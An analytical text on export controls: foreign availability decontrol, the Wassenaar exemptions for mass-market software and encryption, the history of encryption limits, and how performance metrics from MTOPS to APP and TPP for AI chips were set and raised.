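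The finding covered only ordinary home and office computers with up to 39 megabits (about 4.9 megabytes) of main memory and 1,320 megabits (165 megabytes) of total storage. TIME's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reported that more powerful models, such as the Macintosh II and IBM computers with the newer 80386 processor, remained under strict control.

Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney called in reporters the next day to object that the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". He would have preferred to release less sophisticated computers. Current and former Pentagon officials said the machines would be useful in large networks, which could improve Soviet military research, logistics and communications. One former official pointed out that US forces in Europe used the much simpler Apple II to plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons.

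Cheney was also unhappy about the procedure. Press reports had wrongly said that he had approved the decision, and officials said the Commerce Department had not needed to notify him or the president in advance. The White House announced that President Bush supported Mosbacher, and a Cheney aide told TIME that the defense secretary would not ask for a reversal.

CoCom then broadened the decision. The July announcement had left out laptops at the Pentagon's insistence and set the limit at IBM's PS/2 Model 30. The final order, effective 15 August, freed laptops and the more capable Model 50 as well. Lachica (1989), in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, attributed the additions to pressure from the allies, some of whom had wanted to go much further. The order kept controls on military versions and on certain graphics workstations, even those no more powerful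 than the freed desktops. Exporters to the Soviet bloc also had to ship complete systems, so that buyers couldn't order the parts separately for other uses.

Mosbacher had good evidence that the computers were available but weaker evidence that the control was futile, because a list of 70 vendors shows who sells a product but not how many units reach the Soviet Union. The country had an estimated 300,000 personal computers, while the market research firm Dataquest put the potential market at 20 million. Dataquest also expected the new policy to double Western sales there within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. PC Makers See No Immediate Surge in Soviet Bloc Sales*. If that forecast was right, the control had been preventing many sales. The Pentagon's point about networks also depended on quantity, since a network needs many computers.

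By contrast, Steven Popper, an economist at the US research institute RAND, told the newspaper that Soviet-bloc buyers could already get AT-type equipment and often found it harder to pay for than to obtain. He expected the immediate effect to be mainly symbolic. Apple and IBM also played down the likely sales. On this view, a shortage of hard currency limited Soviet purchases more than the licence rules did.

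Neither account addresses Cheney's claim that the computers were militarily useful, and the finding did not have to address it. Only the president could have kept the control on that ground, and he had political reasons not to. He had just visited Poland and Hungary and promised more trade in high technology, and the United States was the only CoCom member still opposed to these sales. The case shows that the procedure could overcome one department's objection, but not that it could have overcome the reluctance of a president or of allies.

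### What the 2018 Act kept

Some legislators wanted to make foreign availability decisive. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the 106th Congress (1999–2000), a speaker described a bill that would have let companies export an item to almost anyone without a licence if it met the bill's definition of foreign availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the 1979 Act, gave foreign availability much less weight.

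The 2018 Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a US control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address" such cases. The Act doesn't define the mechanism, set a deadline or require decontrol when foreign availability is found. The government could meet the requirement by negotiating with the other suppliers and leaving the control in place.

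The old procedure survives because a transitional clause in the 2018 Act keeps existing regulations in force until the government changes them. In June 2026, Part 768 still cited the 1979 Act as its authority and gave CoCom a role in reviewing decontrols. It also still listed Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania as controlled countries, though all five are now in NATO and the EU. A company could in principle file a claim that Estonia can get an item from abroad, and the bureau would have to judge the claim by the needs of the Estonian armed forces.

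More importantly, Congress once set the main deadlines and the limit on the president's override by statute, but they now rest on a regulation that the executive branch can rewrite. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on court review of federal agencies. A company can appeal a negative finding within the Commerce Department, but it would have little chance of getting a court to overturn one. It can't appeal a presidential override at all.

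If the United States controls an emerging technology before its partners do, a separate clause of the 2018 Act requires the State Department to propose it to the relevant regime for listing. If the regime has not listed the technology within three years, the responsible US agency "may determine" whether security still justifies the unilateral control, but it does not have to.

### Objections to the test

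Availability is hard to measure, as the delays of the 1980s showed. Officials must find out what foreign factories produce, whether they would sell to a particular country and how much its armed forces need. New information can also overturn a finding. In the dispute over chip-wiring machines, the Defense Department produced evidence late in the process that it claimed disproved foreign availability.

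The regulations deal with this by accepting indirect evidence that supply is plentiful, such as civilian use of the item abroad or signs that a country isn't trying to buy it in the West. GAO thought the evidence in the cases it reviewed was probably the best that officials could get. Uncertainty is a poor reason to favour the existing control, because keeping it also depends on an estimate that it denies the buyer something.

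A second difficulty is that a rival's product may be worse than it looks in a catalogue. It may break down more often, or its maker may offer no repairs. Part 768 covers this by including maintainability and service life in the comparison. But comparable quality can also be too strict a test. A foreign machine half as fast as the American one may fail it and still do everything a weapons programme requires, which makes the control futile. The older word, "sufficient", was closer to the right test, although officials tended to apply it against exporters.

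Critics can also object that exporters supply much of the evidence and profit from the result. Companies filed ten of the first 35 claims, and advisory committees, which include industry members, certified another seven. But exporters know the market best, and the bureau must also gather its own evidence and consult the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. If the Defense Department really never challenged a negative finding, it had the opposite bias.

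Such a contest can produce sound decisions if each side sees the other's evidence, but in the 1980s neither department did. Commerce invited Defense officials to read its files on site, but Defense replied that it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies. Defense also did not supply documents to support its own position. GAO recommended that the two departments set up procedures for sharing all their evidence.

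The most serious objection is that decontrol can itself create availability. If the United States decontrols a product because Taiwan sells it, American companies add to the supply, and other governments can cite those sales when they decontrol their own products. A single outside supplier can thus start a series of relaxations that no government would have chosen at the outset. Countries can also become suppliers before anyone has agreed to decontrol. In the late 1980s a British company signed a $450 million contract to build a plant in Soviet Armenia that could make 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. Britain refused to submit the deal to CoCom.

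The duty to negotiate is supposed to prevent this by bringing the outside supplier into the control before anyone relaxes it. That works only if the supplier has something to gain from joining. But keeping the control can also increase foreign supply, because customers who can't buy from American companies buy from competitors, who can spend the revenue on better products. Whether this outweighs the benefit of denying the buyer depends mostly on how close the competitors already are to matching American products. If they are years behind, the control gives them a protected market but still denies the buyer something until they catch up. After that, it does little except help them grow.

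The US official who defended the September 2025 drone policy by citing Turkish and Chinese competition used a looser version of the foreign availability argument, based on lost sales. Part 768 doesn't cover the missile regime's controls, but its standard would also have required evidence that Turkish and Chinese drones were comparable to US ones and that buyers could get enough of them.

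## Exemptions for mass-market products and public information

The Wassenaar list includes notes that exempt most software and many encryption products sold to the general public, as well as published information. Exporters can check for themselves whether an item meets the conditions. Nobody has to gather evidence about foreign suppliers and get officials to accept it, as they would for a release on grounds of foreign availability. Members don't have to vote on each item or revise a numerical threshold as products improve.

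### The General Software Note

The General Software Note appears at the front of the dual-use list and applies across its categories. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015), it frees software that meets any one of three descriptions:

- Retailers sell it from stock without restriction (over the counter, by mail order, online or by telephone), and users can install it without substantial further support from the supplier.
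- It is "in the public domain".
- It is the minimum object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised.

The first description covers mass-market software. The words "from stock" exclude programs written to order, and "without restriction" excludes programs whose seller chooses who may buy them. Both conditions concern how software is sold rather than what it can do, so a program that exactly matches a control entry is still exempt if it meets them.

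The General Software Note covers only software, so it does not exempt a thermal camera sold in shops. Some lists treat nuclear software separately. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) applies the note to categories 1 to 9 only. A narrower note for the nuclear category exempts only the code needed to run a licensed item, so retail sale would not exempt a nuclear program.

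Encryption software is the other large exception. The second description applies to software in the information security part of the list, but the first and third do not.

### The Cryptography Note

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The list measures its strength mainly by the length of the key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Entry 5A002.a covers products that use a symmetric algorithm, in which both sides share one key, if the key is longer than 56 bits. For asymmetric algorithms, which use a public key and a private one, the limit is 512 bits for methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and 112 bits for methods that use elliptic curves.

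These limits are very low. A 56-bit key has 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in under three days. The shortest key in AES, the standard cipher today, has 128 bits, so it has 2^72 times as many possible values. Without exemptions, companies would need a licence to export almost any phone, laptop or web browser.

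The Cryptography Note provides the broadest of these exemptions. Hong Kong is not a Wassenaar member but follows the arrangement's wording closely, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—"Information Security"* gives the note as it stood in July 2025. A product must meet four conditions:

- The public can buy it from stock without restriction, through the same four sales channels as in the General Software Note.
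- The user cannot easily change how its encryption works.
- The user can install it without substantial further support from the supplier.
- The exporter can give its national authority the details on request, so that officials can check the other three conditions.

An explanatory note makes the first condition stricter by requiring that the product be of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses, and that buyers be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. A simple price enquiry does not count as a consultation. In borderline cases, national authorities may consider the number of units sold, the price, the skill needed to use the product, and its typical customers.

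Suppose a company sells a file-encryption program on its website for £40. The program uses a 256-bit key and its main purpose is security, so it matches the control entry for encryption software. It is still exempt because it meets the conditions for mass-market products. Anyone with a bank card can download it, and the website shows its price and features. Private users and small firms both have reasons to want it. Users choose a password but can't replace the algorithm, and they can install the program without help. The company also keeps a technical description that it could send to officials.

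The same company also makes a device that encrypts traffic between a customer's data centres, using the same algorithm and key length. A customer has to discuss its network with a sales engineer to get a quotation. The company's staff then install the device, and the customer can load its own algorithm. The strength of the encryption does not affect whether a product qualifies for the exemption, but the device fails the first three conditions, and failing any one would disqualify it. Even if the company prevented customers from changing the algorithm and simplified installation, it would still need a licence because of how it sells the device.

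A second part of the note extends the exemption to components of mass-market products, such as a replacement circuit board for a retail laptop. A component qualifies only if security is not its main function, it does not add to or change the product's encryption, and the supplier does not tailor the component's features to a particular customer.

Other exclusions build on the note. A server, for example, is exempt if its encryption uses only published or commercial standards and is an integral part of a processor that itself meets the note. One retail chip can therefore help exempt many machines built around it. Some nearby exclusions still depend on numerical limits that members would have to update. To qualify, cordless telephones without end-to-end encryption must have a range of less than 400 metres, and certain mobile-network equipment may serve no more than 32 users at once.

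### Published information and basic research

In export control law, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae or manuals. The General Technology Note controls only "required" technology, the part that is peculiarly responsible for achieving the performance described in a control list entry. This information remains controlled even when it is used for an uncontrolled product. The note exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

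The list defines "in the public domain" as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a textbook qualifies even though readers may not copy it. A manual that a company gives customers under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify.

Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not directed primarily at a specific practical aim. A physicist who measures how a new semiconductor conducts electricity is probably doing basic research, but an engineer at the same university who uses the results to design a better radar amplifier is not. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, so it can cover unpublished results.

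The public-domain exclusion is harder to apply when a result is first published, because the information is not yet public. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent a journal his paper on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. The EU list has the same exclusions for basic scientific research and public-domain information, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that neither applied, since the work had a practical aim and the paper contained new information. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exclusions applied.

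A licence requirement can do little to contain information that is already public. The United States relied on similar reasoning in January 2025, when it excluded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from a rule on AI exports.

The two exemptions can give opposite results for the same encryption program. An open-source program may fail the Cryptography Note because any competent user can rewrite its code, yet the General Software Note releases it because the code is public. The condition against user changes therefore probably achieves little for software, since a buyer who wants to modify a cipher can start with an open-source program. It makes more sense for hardware, which is harder to copy and alter.

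### How mass-market encryption was released

Under Wassenaar's first lists, the General Software Note also covered encryption, so retail encryption software was exempt from control whatever its key length. The United States and a few other members controlled it anyway. In December 1998, under American pressure, the members removed retail encryption software from the General Software Note and added a separate note for encryption.

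The 1998 agreement removed controls on all products with symmetric keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This relaxed the controls on hardware but introduced a new control on retail software with longer keys, at least in countries that had applied the old note. The members treated the 64-bit limit as temporary and agreed to revisit it within two years.

The Wassenaar members removed the key-length limit on mass-market encryption in December 2000. In the Hong Kong text, the fourth item in the list of conditions, where the limit used to be, now reads only "Deleted". The 56-bit, 512-bit and 112-bit limits in the main entry remain.

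US rules moved in the same direction, sometimes ahead of Wassenaar and sometimes behind it.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | United States | Moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list; allowed 56-bit exports if companies promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar | Freed symmetric products up to 56 bits and mass-market products up to 64 bits |
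| December 1998 | United States | Dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products |
| January 2000 | United States | Allowed retail products of any key length to go to most destinations after a technical review |
| December 2000 | Wassenaar | Removed the 64-bit limit for mass-market products |
| June 2002 | United States | Extended mass-market treatment to keys longer than 64 bits |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the last of these changes as aligning US rules with Wassenaar. The change came 18 months after the members' decision, but the delay mattered less than usual because the January 2000 rule had already given retail products another exemption.

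Later amendments have mostly clarified which products qualify. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department marks each change with the year of the legal notice that made it: 2013 for the factors that authorities may consider, 2015 for the section on components, and 2021 for the paragraph on prices. In 2025, Hong Kong moved the exclusions for banking and short-range wireless encryption into the definition of the encryption that the entry covers. None of these changes restored a limit on key length for mass-market products.

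### What the lists still control

The UK government's December 2025 list still covers encryption products that do not qualify for an exemption, including many systems that companies and governments buy through negotiated contracts. The list also covers equipment for quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of single particles to share keys, and equipment that generates secret codes for certain radio systems.

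Some items remain controlled however companies sell them, because the Cryptography Note does not cover their entries. These include tools for breaking encryption, tools that bypass a phone's lock to copy its raw memory, and cables that detect tapping. A code-breaking program sold in shops would still need a licence. Publishing the program without restrictions would release it from control, even though the list is meant to keep such tools from hostile armed forces, because the public-domain exemption applies to all software.

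Members have also added algorithms designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Unlike for older methods, the entry sets no minimum key length for these, so a product that uses one to keep data confidential can be covered whatever its strength. In 2022, two Belgian researchers broke one of the examples in the Hong Kong text, Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, with about an hour of computing on an ordinary processor. The Cryptography Note applies to post-quantum products too, so a retail messaging app does not need a licence merely because it uses the new algorithms.

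The EU update of November 2026 added "certain libraries" to the information security controls, according to AEB. Britain stopped issuing a special open licence for encryption products on 1 December 2026, according to Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026). Exporters must apply for a general military or dual-use open licence instead, but can keep using licences they already hold.

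### Had encryption controls already failed?

By the late 1990s, opponents of encryption controls argued that these no longer kept strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Textbooks also described the main algorithms. US rules treated printed source code differently from files, so supporters of the email encryption program PGP exported its code as books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

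The controls also made ordinary users less safe. American companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their browsers abroad, and websites had to support them. Some of that support remained many years after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still trick many browsers and websites into using 512-bit "export" keys, which were weak enough to break.

Supporters of the controls could argue that most people did not use strong encryption, even though it was available. Criminals and foreign officials tended to use whatever came with their software. Keeping strong encryption out of standard products could therefore preserve a good deal of intelligence gathering, even if experts could easily get around the control. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would let drug traffickers, spies and terrorists communicate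 with impunity.

This reply was stronger than the opponents acknowledged. A count of 805 products is weak evidence of how many people had installed one, and the list of 70 computer vendors in the 1989 decision on personal computers has the same weakness. Exporters would also have had less reason to fight the controls if those controls had changed nothing.

But the benefit came from leaving almost everyone's data poorly protected, including that of companies and citizens in the states that imposed the controls. The benefit would also have shrunk as foreign companies built strong encryption into their own products. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council had recommended that the government relax the controls gradually without abolishing them. The changes between 1998 and 2002 came close to that, and the case for them was good even though the controls had not failed completely.

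### The price of automatic release

The main limits on encryption have not changed since 1998, although the products have changed greatly. A performance limit that old would normally be a serious burden on trade, but this one is tolerable because the mass-market exemption releases each new consumer product from control as it reaches the market. Governments do not have to predict how strong encryption will become, and no member can veto the release of a product that meets the conditions.

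However, this adjustment mainly removes controls. If officials decided that a popular program was dangerous, they would need a new agreement to control it again. A company that withdraws a product from general sale can lose the exemption for future exports. In either case, copies already abroad would remain there.

The conditions also reward companies for selling as widely as possible. A company with a borderline product can avoid licensing by publishing its price and accepting every customer. A company that refused suspicious buyers might lose the exemption, because "exclusionary practices" are among the factors authorities may consider. The rules can therefore discourage the customer vetting that governments usually want from exporters of sensitive goods.

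A product can also meet the mass-market conditions while still being militarily useful. Soldiers can use an encrypted messaging app to coordinate an attack, for example. The usual defence of the exemption is that a licence requirement would not keep such an app from an army, since any soldier can download it. This argument is convincing for a product already in general use, but weaker for the first product of its kind, which becomes impossible to control because the seller chooses to release it widely. Officials may not learn of the product until it is on sale.

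Members could reduce this risk by exempting products on general sale only up to a certain level of performance, as they did with the 64-bit limit between 1998 and 2000. Such a limit gives governments time to judge more powerful products, but someone has to keep raising it, which is the problem the exemption was meant to solve.

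## How limits on computer performance were raised and remeasured

Governments have repeatedly had to raise the performance limit for computers because ordinary office machines kept catching up with older supercomputers. Engineers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to design the F-22 fighter. Most new desktop computers in 2004 performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006).

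Officials have changed how they measure computer performance as well as the limit. Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 2005, and in 2022 the United States added a separate measure for artificial intelligence (AI) chips.

### The US limits in MTOPS

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS. From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, which were in tier 1, needed no licence, while sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially prohibited. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

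The table gives the level above which an exporter needed an individual licence for a tier 3 country. The 1994 figure predates the tiers.

| Announced | US limit in MTOPS | Increase for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones (from early 2000) | 1.8 times |
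| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months on average. It did not change for the first three and a half years, then rose five times in the next 30 months.

The 28,000 MTOPS limit was cautious and soon went out of date. According to GAO's December 2000 review, the White House based it on industry forecasts for the next six months. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit about 8% higher. President Clinton had to raise it again within five months. He also said he would prefer to end the controls on computers altogether, because no meaningful standard existed, but a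 1997 law prevented this.

The 190,000 limit left much more room for computers to get faster. It matched the performance of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, a kind of server that almost no one made yet, and it lasted four years.

The United States made this last increase alone, through a licence exception that left the computers on its control list. According to GAO, the other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 in August 2002, so American companies could sell computers almost seven times as powerful without an individual licence. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make it harder to reach consensus on other items. By December 2005, Wassenaar's limit was also 190,000.

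### What CTP measured, and how clusters got round it

MTOPS was the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), which US officials used from 1991 to 2006. CTP estimated how many operations a computer could perform in a second if nothing ever slowed it down. The exporter took each processor's calculating rate, R, and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it worked on:

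Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length/96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The exporter then added the processors' ratings together, discounting each one after the first. According to manufacturers' figures in GAO's 1999 review, one 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS and a computer with eight of them at 8,983, about seven times as much.

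A theoretical peak is convenient for export control because exporters can calculate it without running a test, and software changes do not affect it. But CTP depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out the time the processor spent fetching data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. As chips became more complex, the calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and even experts disagreed on the result.

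Clusters caused a more serious problem, which no formula for rating a single computer could prevent. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network. Each computer can be below the limit, and the buyer can connect them after delivery. By 2000, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new US limit. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had one.

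Clusters were not perfect substitutes for supercomputers, so the controls could still deny a buyer convenience and reliability, though no longer raw computing power. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone high-performance computer.

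GAO's 2000 review also collected ideas for replacing the system. One was to count processors, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. Sandia National Laboratory suggested setting the limit at a multiple of the performance of processors that had entered mass production. The Commerce Department would identify these processors and set the limit every six months, or when industry petitioned. Other experts suggested using a rank on the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers, so that the limit would rise as the computers on the list became more powerful.

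Indexing of this kind would have removed most of the delay between a new product and a new limit. A US official objected that under the sales-based version the market would determine the limit, whatever the security risk. But the officials who prepared the 2002 increase told GAO that they had already based it on sales trends and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

### The evidence behind the increases

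The 1996 limits relied on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense Departments. It concluded that US computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and uncontrollable, and that computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. The civilian limit for tier 3 countries was also 7,000 MTOPS.

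The study judged controllability by six factors: a computer's power, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether it was sold through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. A computer became uncontrollable when tracking it cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. The study estimated that this happened about two years after a model went on open sale, because customers began to replace their machines and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones.

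GAO reviewed the study in 1998 and found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study did not estimate the cost of tracking, and its threshold for how many units officials could track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study described anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from them without restrictions. This finding addressed only part of the Stanford argument. If thousands of American machines are being resold, a buyer may get one even if no foreign company makes anything similar.

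The new rules also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. Concerned about proliferation, Congress had already passed the 1997 law, which required the president to justify each increase in the limit by reporting to lawmakers on foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly freed computers, and how those uses would affect US security.

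GAO found fault with every justification it reviewed under this law. It accepted the account of military uses in the 1999 report to Congress, but not those in the later reports. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-funded study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. By 2002, computers at or below the proposed limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs.

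None of the justifications assessed what particular countries could do with the machines. The Stanford researchers had asked US security agencies for this information while updating their study in 1998, but received few answers. But in June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. A country building its first simple weapon could manage with personal computers.

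The White House had in effect already answered the complaint about military uses. In its 1999 report, it accepted that armed forces used computers at every level of performance, so no limit could separate the harmless ones from the rest. It wanted to release computers that were too widely available to control. By that reasoning, a long list of military applications would not have changed the decision, but the whole case depended on whether the computers really were that widely available.

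The White House told Congress that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies. GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market and no suitable software. Commerce had not carried out a formal foreign availability assessment. Its officials said industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for an assessment.

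There was little commercial urgency either. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15 of them.

The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but argued that clusters had made control ineffective anyway. GAO replied by citing the Defense Department's finding that clusters were inferior, although GAO's own 2000 report had called the controls ineffective because of clusters. Raising the limit would weaken control only slightly if clusters could do the same work, but the old limit still had some value if they could not. Whether they could probably depended on the task, which is why the missing assessment of foreign users mattered.

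GAO later closed its 2002 recommendation, that Congress consider enforcing the reporting law before any further change, as not implemented.

### Adjusted peak performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new metric, adjusted peak performance (APP), using a formula developed by one of the US Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. The Wassenaar members adopted it unanimously at their Plenary that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into US law on 24 April.

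APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need many digits to keep rounding errors from building up. For a computer with n processors, the formula is:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion 64-bit operations a processor can perform per second (teraflops). W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Vector supercomputers get the higher weight because they came closer to their theoretical peak on the programs that concerned officials.

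The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates APP for several systems. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 gigahertz and performing two operations per cycle has a rate of 0.0052 teraflops, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these processors has an APP of 0.00624 WT, and a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 similar processors has an APP of 6.39 WT.

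A cluster of 1,024 of the four-processor servers connected by Ethernet has 4,096 processors, as many as the Cray. Its APP is still only 0.00624 WT, because processors linked by a standard network do not count together. The Cray's processors all count because they are linked by a special-purpose network. APP thus ranked single machines better than CTP had, but it left ordinary clusters outside the control, which officials had in effect accepted they could not control.

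President Bush told Congress in a letter on 3 February 2006 that the new US level would be 0.75 WT (White House, 2006). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had chosen this figure over the others they had considered, because the officials had not documented their steps. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence at the new level.

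Officials had based their view of foreign availability partly on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers. The Commerce Department considered the list reliable because manufacturers would lose credibility if they exaggerated, and the Defense Department said the ratings agreed with its own tests. Neither department told GAO how many computers it had compared. Exaggeration seems unlikely, but a list of installed computers is poor evidence of what a Chinese or Russian laboratory could have bought.

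The Defense Department also argued that listing every military use was impractical, and that many of the 29 computers were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's armed forces.

Wassenaar members have kept the metric and raised the limit.

| Wassenaar decision | Limit in WT |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 |
| By early 2013 | 3 |
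| December 2013 | 8 |
| December 2014 | 12.5 |
| December 2015 | 16 |
| December 2017 | 29 |
| December 2021 | 70 |

Wikipedia dates the replacement of APP to 2007, but this is wrong. Members were still setting the limit in weighted teraflops 14 years later.

A recent server chip shows how much room the limit leaves. Intel's Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has 128 cores, each of which can perform 32 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle. At its base speed of 2 gigahertz, the calculation is:

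- R = 128 × 32 × 2 billion = 8.19 teraflops
- APP = 0.3 × 8.19 = 2.46 WT

The lower weight applies because each of the chip's registers holds only eight 64-bit numbers, and the definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64. One of these chips rates more than three times the 2006 limit. A server with two of them rates 4.9 WT, or 7% of the 70 WT limit. The four-processor server in the 2006 guide rated less than 1% of the limit then in force, so ordinary servers are now closer to the limit even though it has risen 93-fold.

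### Why the computer limit misses AI chips

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors much better than scientific simulations do. AI developers therefore use short numbers, often of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which take up less memory and let a chip perform many more operations at once. APP doesn't count operations on these shorter numbers, so a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. CTP did count them, but at a reduced weight.

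The United States measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations per second by their bit length:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs, in trillions per second, and the formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The exporter uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a company from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. For example, a chip that performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

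Nvidia's H200, for example, can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Its APP is 0.3 × 67, or 20.1 WT, and its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The next table applies the same calculations to two other Nvidia chips, using the company's published figures.

| Chip | 64-bit teraflops | APP in WT | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
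| H20 | 1 | 0.3 | 296 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 67 | 20.1 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4,500 | At least 36,000 |

The B300 is the newest and by far the most powerful of the three for AI, but by APP it rates far below the H200 and even below the Intel server chip. Nvidia gave it little 64-bit capacity because its AI customers did not need it. Eight H200s joined by Nvidia's high-speed links would rate about 161 WT, which exceeds Wassenaar's limit, while eight B300s would rate about 3 WT.

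The rule on standard networks leaves a second gap. Large AI data centres commonly join their servers by Ethernet or InfiniBand, and the 2006 guide names both as networks whose processors need not be added together. A data centre with 100,000 chips can therefore be treated as a single server when its APP is calculated.

### The US limits on AI chips

The United States set its first limits on AI chips in October 2022, without waiting for Wassenaar. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both scored at least 4,800, by the calculation later named TPP, and could transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600.

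The second condition was meant to address clusters, since training a large AI model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. It was also easy to design around. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but a slower transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, which it could sell without a licence. Buyers could partly compensate for the slower connection through programming.

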